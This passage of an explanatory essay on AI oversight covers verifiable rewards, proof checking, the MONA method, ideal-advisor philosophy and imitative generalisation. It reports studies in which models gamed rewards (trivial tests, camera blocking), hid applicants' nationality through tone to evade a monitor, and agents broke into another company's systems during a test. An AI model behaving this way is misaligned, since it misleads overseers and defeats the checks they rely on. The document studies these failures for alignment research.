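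Some people expect training on a wide range of checkable tasks to also improve fuzzy work, and language models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably, so it is not the kind of fuzzy task that causes the problem. They think models probably write well because they were trained on good feedback about similar writing.

They also argue that alignment research cannot rely on mistakes being corrected over time, as science usually does. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905, and the delay did no great harm. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. AIs doing the research may also make kinds of errors that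 human reviewers don't look for. For instance, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

This argument gives good reasons to think that serious errors could survive review even if the AI systems are not deliberately sabotaging the research, but it does not show how often they would. To find out, Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, or research problems solved too recently for the system to have learned the results.

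### What automated researchers have achieved

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether language models could help to align themselves. AI agents proposed ideas for weak-to-strong training and ran their own experiments. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes a broader experiment, in which AI agents looked for training methods and data that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, without making the model less capable. The agents could measure their progress on publicly available safety tests. The best methods significantly reduced all ten behaviours. These methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times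 larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Anthropic reported that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. This doesn't show that the agents started with better ideas, because they could test and revise their methods repeatedly, while the people submitted theirs without this feedback. However, giving the agents the human researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve their results, so they may not need expert guidance on problems of this kind.

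These results are good evidence that AI agents can fix alignment failures that people know how to measure, and that the fixes can carry over to new tests and larger models. They are consistent with the view of Bowkis and colleagues, who expect agents to take on measurable work first and worry about judgements that no test can settle. For example, someone still has to decide whether a better score on a deception test means a model would be honest when much more was at stake.

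This judgement becomes harder if agents also choose the measures. People invented PGR and the safety tests and can argue about their weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if an agent invents a measure with a flaw nobody notices, the flaw will affect all later research that tries to improve the score.

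## Learning from measured results instead of from people

When a computer can score attempts at a task, an AI system can learn the task without copying people or waiting for them to judge its attempts. It tries many things and does more of whatever scores well. Nobody has to know the best behaviour in advance, so the system can learn skills that no person has shown it. This happened first in board games and is now happening in mathematics.

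### Learning a game from its rules

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without any human games. Given a position, its neural network predicted which moves were promising and who would win.

1. The program played against itself. Before each move, it used the network's predictions to search through possible continuations, and this usually found a better move than the network's first guess.
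2. The rules determined who had won.
3. The network trained to predict the moves that the search had favoured and the result of the game.
4. The improved network played the next games.

This resembles iterated amplification, with a search program replacing the human who combines answers from several copies of the model. The main difference is that the result of each game corrects the network when both it and the search are wrong.

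Self-play also provides opponents of the right strength. A beginner learns little from losing every game to a champion, but a program that plays a copy of itself always faces an opponent about as good as it is. AlphaZero started by playing almost at random and went on to beat the chess program Stockfish.

Language models can generate their own exercises. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model sets programming problems and solves them, while a program runs the code to check the answers. The model earns one reward for correct solutions and another for setting problems that are neither trivial nor impossible.

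### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies trial and error to language models. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The multiples of 3 add up to 1,683 and the multiples of 5 to 1,050. Multiples of 15 are in both lists, so their total of 315 has to be subtracted once, which leaves 2,418. A solution that omits this step gives 2,733. If the model writes eight solutions, and two reach 2,418 while six reach 2,733, the checking program gives the two correct solutions a reward of 1 and the others 0.

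A widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

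To see the effect of one update, imagine that the model has a single adjustable number, *x*, and remembers to subtract 315 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). For a probability of 25%, *x* is −1.10. A small increase in *x* raises the logarithm of a correct solution's probability by 0.75 times the increase, and lowers that of a wrong solution by 0.25 times the increase. Weighting these effects by the advantages and averaging over the eight solutions gives

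[2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × (−0.58) × (−0.25)] / 8 ≈ 0.43.

If the update adds this amount to *x*, the new value is −0.67 and the chance of a correct solution rises from 25% to 34%. A real model has billions of adjustable numbers, and GRPO limits how far each update can move them.

Nobody showed the model the missing step or told it where the mistake was. A majority vote would have chosen 2,733, so the model learned something from the check that it would not have learned from pooling its answers. But if all eight solutions had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing, so the model must sometimes succeed before training can make it succeed more often.

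Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. The survey by Yang and colleagues cites evidence that it can help a model find correct answers in fewer attempts while narrowing the range of problems it can solve at all. Longer training has extended that range on some difficult programming tasks but not on others. Some models have improved even when the rewards were random or depended only on the format of the answer, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that the reward taught the skill.

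### Where the evidence for a reward comes from

Yang and colleagues distinguish three sources of reward that do not need a new human judgement for each attempt.

| Source of reward | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model statistics | The model's confidence, or agreement among its answers | It rewards mistakes that the model makes consistently |
| Stored references | How likely a known answer becomes after the model's reasoning | The reference may be only one of many good answers |
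| Observable consequences | A program passes its tests, or a player wins a game | The tests or rules may leave out something important |

In the addition problem, rewarding agreement would reinforce the six solutions that reached 2,733, making that mistake more common. Models trained on their own majority votes have improved at first and then collapsed into giving the same stock answers. Checking answers against a stored reference avoids this, but the method still depends heavily on people if someone has to write a new answer for every problem.

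Observable consequences are the most independent of the three, because the model can't improve its score just by becoming more confident. But people usually choose the tests, and they can make mistakes. A test that rejects some correct answers usually slows learning, but one that accepts some wrong answers can do more harm, because the model may learn to produce exactly those answers.

The overseer of the contract translation could use an automatic reward without reading any Portuguese. A method called TRANS ZERO trains a system by having it translate a text, translate the result back and compare the meaning with the original. But the system could translate *resolução* wrongly as "resolution", then turn it back into *resolução* and get a perfect score. The correct translation, "termination for breach", might come back as a different Portuguese phrase and score lower. A court ruling on the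 deposit would be better evidence, but rulings come too late and too rarely to train on.

### Why mathematics is the main case

Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can easily check a numerical answer, but proofs are harder to check. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that AI could soon solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition conditions, because training would need people to grade long proofs. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The next month, OpenAI reported that a model had solved five of that year's six problems and that three former medallists had graded its proofs.

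Research problems are even harder to grade. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge that experts had drawn from their own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably right, but that the experts had found a mistake in one it had been confident about.

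A proof assistant removes much of this work. Lean, the best-known one, is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so that a computer can check every step. The result of that check can also serve as a reward in training. Yang and colleagues describe Kimina Prover, which learns from whether Lean accepts its proofs, and STP, in which one part of the system proposes statements for another part to prove.

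In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten long-standing open problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an AI model produced the mathematical arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for a model already on sale. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files never use "sorry", which marks a skipped step.

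The October release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems in an evaluation and published 722 manuscripts from it, grouped into 372 families of related results. Most results came from a single fixed procedure and took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

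Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. One contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, who looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

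Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some unverified proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he calls on OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model handles well.

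These releases are strong evidence that AI systems can prove results that mathematicians had not managed to. They are weaker evidence about verifiable rewards, because OpenAI used Lean here to check finished arguments, and the results don't show how much of the model's ability came from training on checkable problems.

### What a proof checker settles

If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, barring a fault in Lean itself. This holds even if nobody understands the proof. Someone who could never follow 249 pages of argument can therefore rely on the result after reading only the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

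But a person still has to confirm that the formal statement says what was meant. Consider the twin prime conjecture, which holds that pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 never run out. A correct version would be:

For every number *N*, there is a number *p* greater than *N* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime.

Someone might instead write:

For every number *N*, there is a number *p* such that, if *p* is greater than *N*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime.

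The second version is trivially true. We can always choose *p* = *N*, which is not greater than *N*, so the requirement about primes never applies. Lean would correctly accept a proof of one or two lines, and the twin prime conjecture would still be open.

Mistakes like this are especially likely to matter if a system writes both the statement and the proof and earns a reward when Lean accepts them. A statement that is accidentally too weak is easier to prove, so training could make such statements more common. In OpenAI's August release, the model also translated its own arguments, so somebody needs to compare the formal statements with the original problems.

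Lean's failure to accept a proof can also mislead because, as Yang and colleagues point out, running out of time is not a refutation. Checking a proof also doesn't establish whether the result is new, important or properly credited. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. The company denied this, and checking the proof again would not resolve the dispute.

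### Where measured results stop helping

Most tasks have nothing like a proof checker, and many have no quick result to measure. A transit system takes years to build, and no city can build eight to see which score above average. Developers could test designs in a simulator, but then the AI would learn what works in the simulator, which may not work in a real city.

Results that arrive quickly may not measure what the overseer wants. Models asked to find a general rule behind some examples have learned to list the examples instead, because the checker tested only those. This is called reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. After OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that the agents had seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked.

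Sometimes a system succeeds in a way nobody can explain. In 2016, AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later recognised it as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a move that leads to a win is good even if it looks strange. When the reward is imperfect, a strange action with a high score might be a discovery or might exploit a flaw in the scoring, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

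For this reason, Christiano prefers to avoid "the reward signal provided by nature", even for tasks where good feedback is available. In his Arbital essay on apprenticeship learning, he writes that with most approaches, the difficulty is keeping a system's behaviour as intended while its abilities grow. He suspects that rewards from the environment inherently have this difficulty. He would rather face the difficulty of apprenticeship learning, which is getting the system to perform as well as possible. He also expects more and more of the tasks people want done to lack clear reward signals, so methods that don't need them will be necessary anyway.

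Ignoring measured results discards useful information when the measure is sound. A chess program trained without game results would lose its best source of information. Christiano's argument is stronger for tasks such as running a company, where a more capable system has more opportunities to raise measured profit in ways its owners would not want.

### Rewarding only steps the overseer approves

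Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to keep trial and error but make the overseer responsible for looking ahead. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the outcome. The system can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer at the time.

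The researchers, at Google DeepMind, tried this on a model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 0.9 for correctness, but the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, thorough tests lead to a total reward of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and trivial ones to 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, which favours trivial tests. With MONA, only the correctness reward counts when the model writes the tests, so both kinds earn 0.9 and the model has no incentive to make them trivial.

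The experiment's results largely matched this arithmetic. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA and the same feedback, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by tests it had never seen.

In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the decision that earned the reward, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions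 of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model with ordinary training still hid the information, so the monitor can't have been the main reason for the hiding. The researchers attribute it to habits the model had before this training.

The third experiment was a simple grid game in which a program could score twice by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's data that programs with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. Programs trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. However, the approval was calculated from a strategy already known to be good, so we can learn little from the result about overseers who don't know how to do the task.

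Heath then replaced this ideal approval with approval learned from examples. In the best of these small trials, the program never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have needed more practice. The trial does not show whether cheating would return as the program improved.

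### What the approval may depend on

The protection disappears if the approval depends on what actually happens. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval for each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of the text, and nationality affected the decisions again. This result conflicts with RLHS, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they rate an AI assistant. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to have evaluators judge in advance and to use other methods, such as scalable oversight, against flattering answers.

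The overseer can decide how much to approve of a step in several ways. The safest is to ask whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone, but this rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually recommend asking how useful the step would be if the system continued the task. The overseer could also ask a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. That would allow more sophisticated plans, but bettors might correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the system would get it by cheating.

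MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. MONA also can't prevent a model from flattering a user in a single reply. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which may be difficult if one step by a very capable system can have large effects.

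### The cost in performance

A system trained with MONA can do better than its overseer, because recognising a useful step is often easier than thinking of it. But it will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because human experts did not see its value in advance. They developed the method for future AI systems that might cheat in ways nobody notices. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could usually detect and correct.

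How much performance a system loses under MONA depends on what its overseer understands. If Go players had already known why the 37th move was strong, they could have approved it in advance, and a system trained with MONA could have learned it. Grandmasters have since gained this kind of understanding of some chess ideas from AlphaZero.

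## Using knowledge the overseer does not have

A system trained with MONA can only take steps whose value its overseer sees in advance, which leaves much of the system's knowledge unused. Researchers often say they want AI systems to use such knowledge, but they can mean at least four things by this, and each requires something different from the overseer.

### Four ways to use what the machine knows

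The system can use its knowledge to choose how to do the task, while the overseer judges only the result. AlphaGo used its knowledge this way, and someone who didn't understand why its 37th move was strong could still see who won the game. Judging the result doesn't help with the contract, because the overseer would approve a smooth translation of *resolução* whether or not the system had used its knowledge of the word.

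The overseer could also learn what the system knows. Half a page on the two Portuguese words for ending a contract would be enough to check the deposit clause. The overseer could then use the lesson for unplanned purposes, such as asking the supplier who decides whether someone has broken the agreement. But learning enough to check every clause could take years. The overseer also needs a way to test the lesson, since a false one would be just as easy to learn.

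Relying on the system's report that *resolução* means termination for breach is much quicker than learning why it means that, but the overseer still can't tell a true report from a false one. Getting a system to report its latent knowledge, which is information it uses internally but may not report, is itself a research problem.

Finally, the system can do what the overseer would want if they knew what it knows. An overseer who understood the clause would want the English to mention breach, so the system includes it, and nobody has to learn or check anything. The informed overseer's wishes are easy to define for a translation, because learning one legal term doesn't change what a person wants from a translator. They are harder to define if the system also has to decide whether to sign, because an overseer who knew all of Brazilian commercial law and the finances of every possible supplier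 might want to be in a different business. The system would have to predict the wishes of this better-informed person, who doesn't exist and so can't correct it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person's wishes should count.

### What a fully informed person would want

People can get what they want and be no better off. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. This suggests that what is good for her is what she would want if she knew all the facts.

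The idea needs adjusting because someone who wants to see a film ought to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would already know, so wouldn't want to look. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore defined a person's good as what their fully informed self, thinking about their actual situation, would want them to want. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this informed self an Ideal Advisor.

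Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. Murphy (1999) quotes his central complaint that the limitations removed by full information help to shape our ability to value things. LessWrong contributor crazy88 and a co-author summarise four of Sobel's objections.

One problem is that people's outlooks change, so a person's informed self at 20 and their informed self at 60 may give conflicting advice. Picking one seems arbitrary, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other.

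Two more objections concern how the advisor could become informed. Sobel claims that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. The advisor would therefore have to live each possible life, forget it before living the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life alongside hundreds of others may be nothing like living it, so the advisor might still misjudge it. The process might also drive the advisor insane.

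Lastly, an advisor used to near-perfection might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. People might likewise judge, unfairly, that they would be better off dead than living with a severe brain injury.

Rosati makes two further objections, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. The advisor may not care about the same things as the person. For example, a tactless man's advisor needs empathy to appreciate how much the man hurts his friends. If the man has no empathy himself, his advisor's wishes may mean nothing to him, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order what an imaginary chocolate-lover would choose.

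Her other objection is that the advisor may be impossible. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream does not change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness changes who the person becomes. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have no settled character on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

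As a repair, Norlin also suggests giving the advisor only the information the person is capable of knowing. Rosati had considered a similar restriction in the work of Richard Brandt, who counted only available information, and thought it invited fairly obvious objections. For instance, the sweethearts' marriage would be a mistake even if nobody could have found out beforehand that they were incompatible. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis that responds to Rosati, treats people's ideals as part of what motivates them. On this view, a tactless man who would like to be kinder has a reason to listen to a kinder advisor.

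Another reply applies specifically to AI. crazy88 and a co-author examined Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They point out that such a system needs only a reasonable estimate of what is good for someone, whereas the philosophers were looking for a definition that is right in every case. The system could make this estimate by simulating many versions of the person, starting from different ages and developing in different directions, and having them vote and bargain like a parliament. The voting and bargaining would settle disagreements between the versions, and none of them would have to live several lives and forget them.

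This is only a partial reply. A parliament of improved selves might still look down on the original. No member would have lived all the lives they had to compare, and if most ways of developing a person lead to insanity, members picked at random would mostly be insane. The simulated selves might also be people in their own right.

These objections are strongest when gaining the missing knowledge would change the overseer. Learning what *resolução* means would not change them, so a system can reasonably translate the clause as an informed overseer would want. Asking it to run the overseer's business on the same principle is much riskier, because its decisions would depend on which informed version of the overseer it predicts.

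### How far the knowledge is from the overseer's reach

The kind of knowledge partly determines whether an overseer can learn it or check a report of it. The examples in the table all concern the contract.

| What the overseer could do | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Work it out from what they know | Two clauses, once in English, together let the supplier keep both the deposit and the goods | More time, or dividing the question |
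| Learn it from data they can read | In 40 English reports of past disputes, this supplier nearly always alleged a breach | Reading the reports |
| Apply it if they had a summary | How Brazilian courts treat deposits, spread over a million judgments | A summary they have reason to trust |
| Not express it in any concept they have | A pattern of wording that predicts disputes but matches no idea that lawyers use | A new concept, perhaps taught through examples |

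An overseer who could read a small amount of data given enough time may need a summary of a larger amount. Nobody can say in advance how much of a machine's knowledge lies outside human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's internal activity, although it was trained without human games. A machine that learns without people may therefore still share many concepts with them. However, most of this evidence comes from looking for concepts that people had already named.

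### Imitative generalisation

Christiano proposed a method for cases where the overseer lacks some knowledge but could apply a summary of it. He called the method "learning the prior", and researchers now often call it "imitative generalisation".

Suppose *D* is a large set of questions with known answers, such as forecasts from past years, and *D*\* is a set of questions whose answers are not known, such as forecasts for the years ahead. Developers would usually train a neural network on *D* and then apply it to *D*\*. If the two sets differ, the network's answers on *D*\* depend on which patterns it happened to learn from *D*, and a sensible person might not rely on those patterns.

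If *D* were small, a person could read it, learn from it and answer the new questions. If there were too many new questions, the person could answer a random sample and a model could learn to answer the rest in the same way. But nobody can read billions of examples. The method therefore searches for *Z*, a piece of background material short enough for a person to use. It might consist of a few pages of rules for extending trends, important assumptions and estimates of key quantities. The best *Z* is the one that maximises

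log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *Z*),

where

- Prior(*Z*) is how likely the person thinks *Z* is to be true before seeing any of the data
- *P*(*y* | *x*, *Z*) is the probability the person would give to the known answer *y* if they saw the question *x* and took *Z* for granted
- the sum runs over every question and answer in *D*.

The score is high if *Z* is believable and leads the person to the known answers. Multiplying the prior by all the probabilities would rank each *Z* in the same order, because the score, a sum of logarithms, is the logarithm of that product. If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule implies that the highest-scoring *Z* is the one the person would consider most likely after taking in all of *D*, even though they only ever have to think about one example at a time.

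It would still take too long for people to make all these judgements, so models learn to predict them.

1. People judge how plausible different versions of *Z* are, and how they would answer questions from *D* if each version were true. They can do this by comparing two options instead of stating probabilities. One model learns to predict the judgements of plausibility and another learns to predict the answers.
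2. A search uses these two models to find a *Z* with a high score.
3. As the search moves to new versions of *Z*, people judge some of those too, and the models keep training.
4. People use the best *Z* to answer a random sample of questions from *D*\*. A final model learns to predict their answers and answers the rest.

In this method, people decide how the lessons from *D* apply to *D*\*. The final model only has to generalize from their answers on a random sample of questions to other questions of the same kind, which neural networks usually do well.

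They don't do it perfectly, and Christiano accepts that the method guarantees good answers only on average. Suppose the final model gives a catastrophic answer once in every 10,000 questions. There is a 90% chance that no such answer would appear among 1,000 training questions, but a 63% chance that at least one would appear in the next 10,000. Developers would need another method to deal with failures this rare.

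### Two rules for recognising a husky

Suppose people have to label photographs of dogs by breed but don't know the breeds. They have a labelled set in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, and an unlabelled set in which some huskies are on grass. At least two rules fit the labelled photographs. Under the first, a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Under the second, a dog is a husky if the bottom half of the picture is mostly white.

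Suppose a person using either rule would give the correct label for each of 100 labelled photographs a probability of 95%. The log likelihood is then 100 × ln 0.95 ≈ −5.1 for both rules. Before seeing any photographs, the person gives the rule about wolves a probability of one in a hundred and the rule about snow one in a million.

| Rule | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
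| White in the bottom half | −13.8 | −5.1 | −18.9 |

The rule about wolves scores 9.2 higher, which makes it 10,000 times more likely. A network trained directly on the photographs might learn the rule about snow instead, because white pixels are easy to detect and nothing in the data contradicts the rule. The network would then probably get the breed wrong if shown a husky on grass.

The prior can't always prevent this. Suppose the labelled set also contains malamutes, which look like wolves too, and none of the malamutes are on snow. The rule about snow might give the correct labels a probability of 99%, against 95% for the rule about wolves. Its advantage is only about 0.04 per photograph, but over 224 photographs it adds up to enough to outweigh the prior. The search would then need to find a better *Z*, such as "huskies look like wolves, and whoever took these photographs found them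 on snow". This *Z* fits the photographs as well as the rule about snow, and people would find it far more plausible. They would know not to rely on snow when labelling other photographs.

For the contract, *Z* could be a Portuguese–English legal glossary. *D* could record, for many Brazilian contracts, the wording about the deposit, how the contract ended and who kept the money. The overseer's prior would probably favour the wrong entry for *resolução*, because the word looks like "resolution". But the right entry would make it easier to predict who kept the deposit. If the overseer initially thought the wrong entry was 20 times more likely, and each record was twice as likely under the right one, five records would be enough to make the right entry more likely. The overseer could then use the glossary to read the clause.

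### Why the search may be too hard

Nobody has an efficient way to search for *Z*. Developers train a neural network by calculating how a small change to each of its numbers would affect the score, but they cannot do this calculation for a paragraph of English. Christiano suggests having people propose or edit versions of *Z*, training a model to imitate this exploration, and then searching within the model's compact internal representation. Even so, finding a good *Z* might be much harder than training a network directly on *D*, and developers would then be tempted to train on *D* instead.

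Words may also be a poor way to convey what the network has learned. People learn dog breeds more easily from pictures than from descriptions, and a text containing everything a network has learned about images would be enormously long. Christiano initially proposed letting *Z* be as big as a library and representing it with another model, which would produce any passage on request. Amplification or debate would then help the person find and use the relevant parts.

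Someone still has to judge how plausible the whole library is. If it contained 1,000 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about one in 23,000. Real claims depend on each other, so the actual probability could be very different, but people can think about only a few claims at once.

Checking claims in small groups can miss a contradiction. Suppose someone tosses two coins, and *Z* contains three claims, that the first coin landed heads, that the second did, and that the two match. Each claim has a probability of one half, and any two have a one in four chance of both being true. The chance that all three are true is also one in four. If the third claim is instead that the coins differ, the probabilities for single claims and pairs stay the same, but the three claims can't all be true. In a debate about whether *Z* is plausible, a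 dishonest debater could cite the pairs as evidence that it is.

People might be able to judge *Z* in small groups of claims if each claim depended on only a few others, but there may be no clear place to divide the claims. For example, a model that generates text can produce a long series of statements that changes gradually from "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" to "ripe tomatoes are usually red". Neighbouring statements are closely related and the two ends are independent, but the connection doesn't stop at any one point between them. People's priors are also unreliable even for simple claims, which is one reason they do experiments.

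### Putting the network itself into Z

*Z* could instead be a neural network with notes explaining what its parts do, such as "this unit detects dogs' ears". Someone who accepted the notes could label photographs by running the network and checking which parts were active. For a blind person, this would be far more practical than following written instructions for finding ears and tails pixel by pixel.

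The notes have to be true, but the network would score just as well on the snowy photographs if someone labelled its snow detector "husky detector". The prior therefore has to depend on how the parts connect. A person who saw that snow could activate the supposed husky detector without ears, tail or fur would find the note implausible.

About a year after proposing the method, Christiano wrote that he had largely moved away from the idea of an enormous *Z* produced by another model. He now expected *Z* to be about as big as the weights of the network trained directly on *D*, and to reflect that network's structure. Otherwise, people using *Z* would probably give worse answers than the network. He added that this seemed very hard and might only restate the original problem.

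If he is right, imitative generalisation and interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, both require a version of the network's knowledge that people can understand. Nobody knows whether one exists for every network. Even if one does, people using *Z* may not do as well as someone who had spent years practising on *D*.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

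*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test of whether people can learn from a chess network's internal activity. The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

The researchers started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training. In each position, they recorded the network's internal activity along the continuation AlphaZero chose and along others it rejected. They represented a concept as a list of weights on this activity, and searched for a list that used few of the network's units and gave the chosen continuation a higher total than the rejected ones at every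 step.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. The researchers therefore applied two filters.

1. They checked whether a machine could learn the concept. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, trained on examples of the concept and then faced new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
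2. They checked whether the concept was new to people. They kept it only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games could. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

All four grandmasters hold or have held world titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

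| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad exchange, and still come out ahead. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles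 on this concept before being taught it and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. The sample of four grandmasters is very small, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. All four saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group of similar players who only practised. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because players at this level already look for such moves routinely, but they can't rule it out.

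The pupils in the experiment also had advantages that most overseers would lack. They were among the best players in the world, so they needed to learn relatively little to follow AlphaZero's ideas. They could also play through each continuation and see for themselves why it worked.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without verbal descriptions of the concepts. Schut and colleagues offer their own descriptions but say that these may be incomplete, and that it isn't obvious what all the examples of a concept have in common. This suggests that people can begin to use knowledge they have no words for. However, an overseer who learned this way would find it hard to tell whether they had learned the machine's concept or a different one that fit the same examples.

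## Getting the machine to report what only it knows

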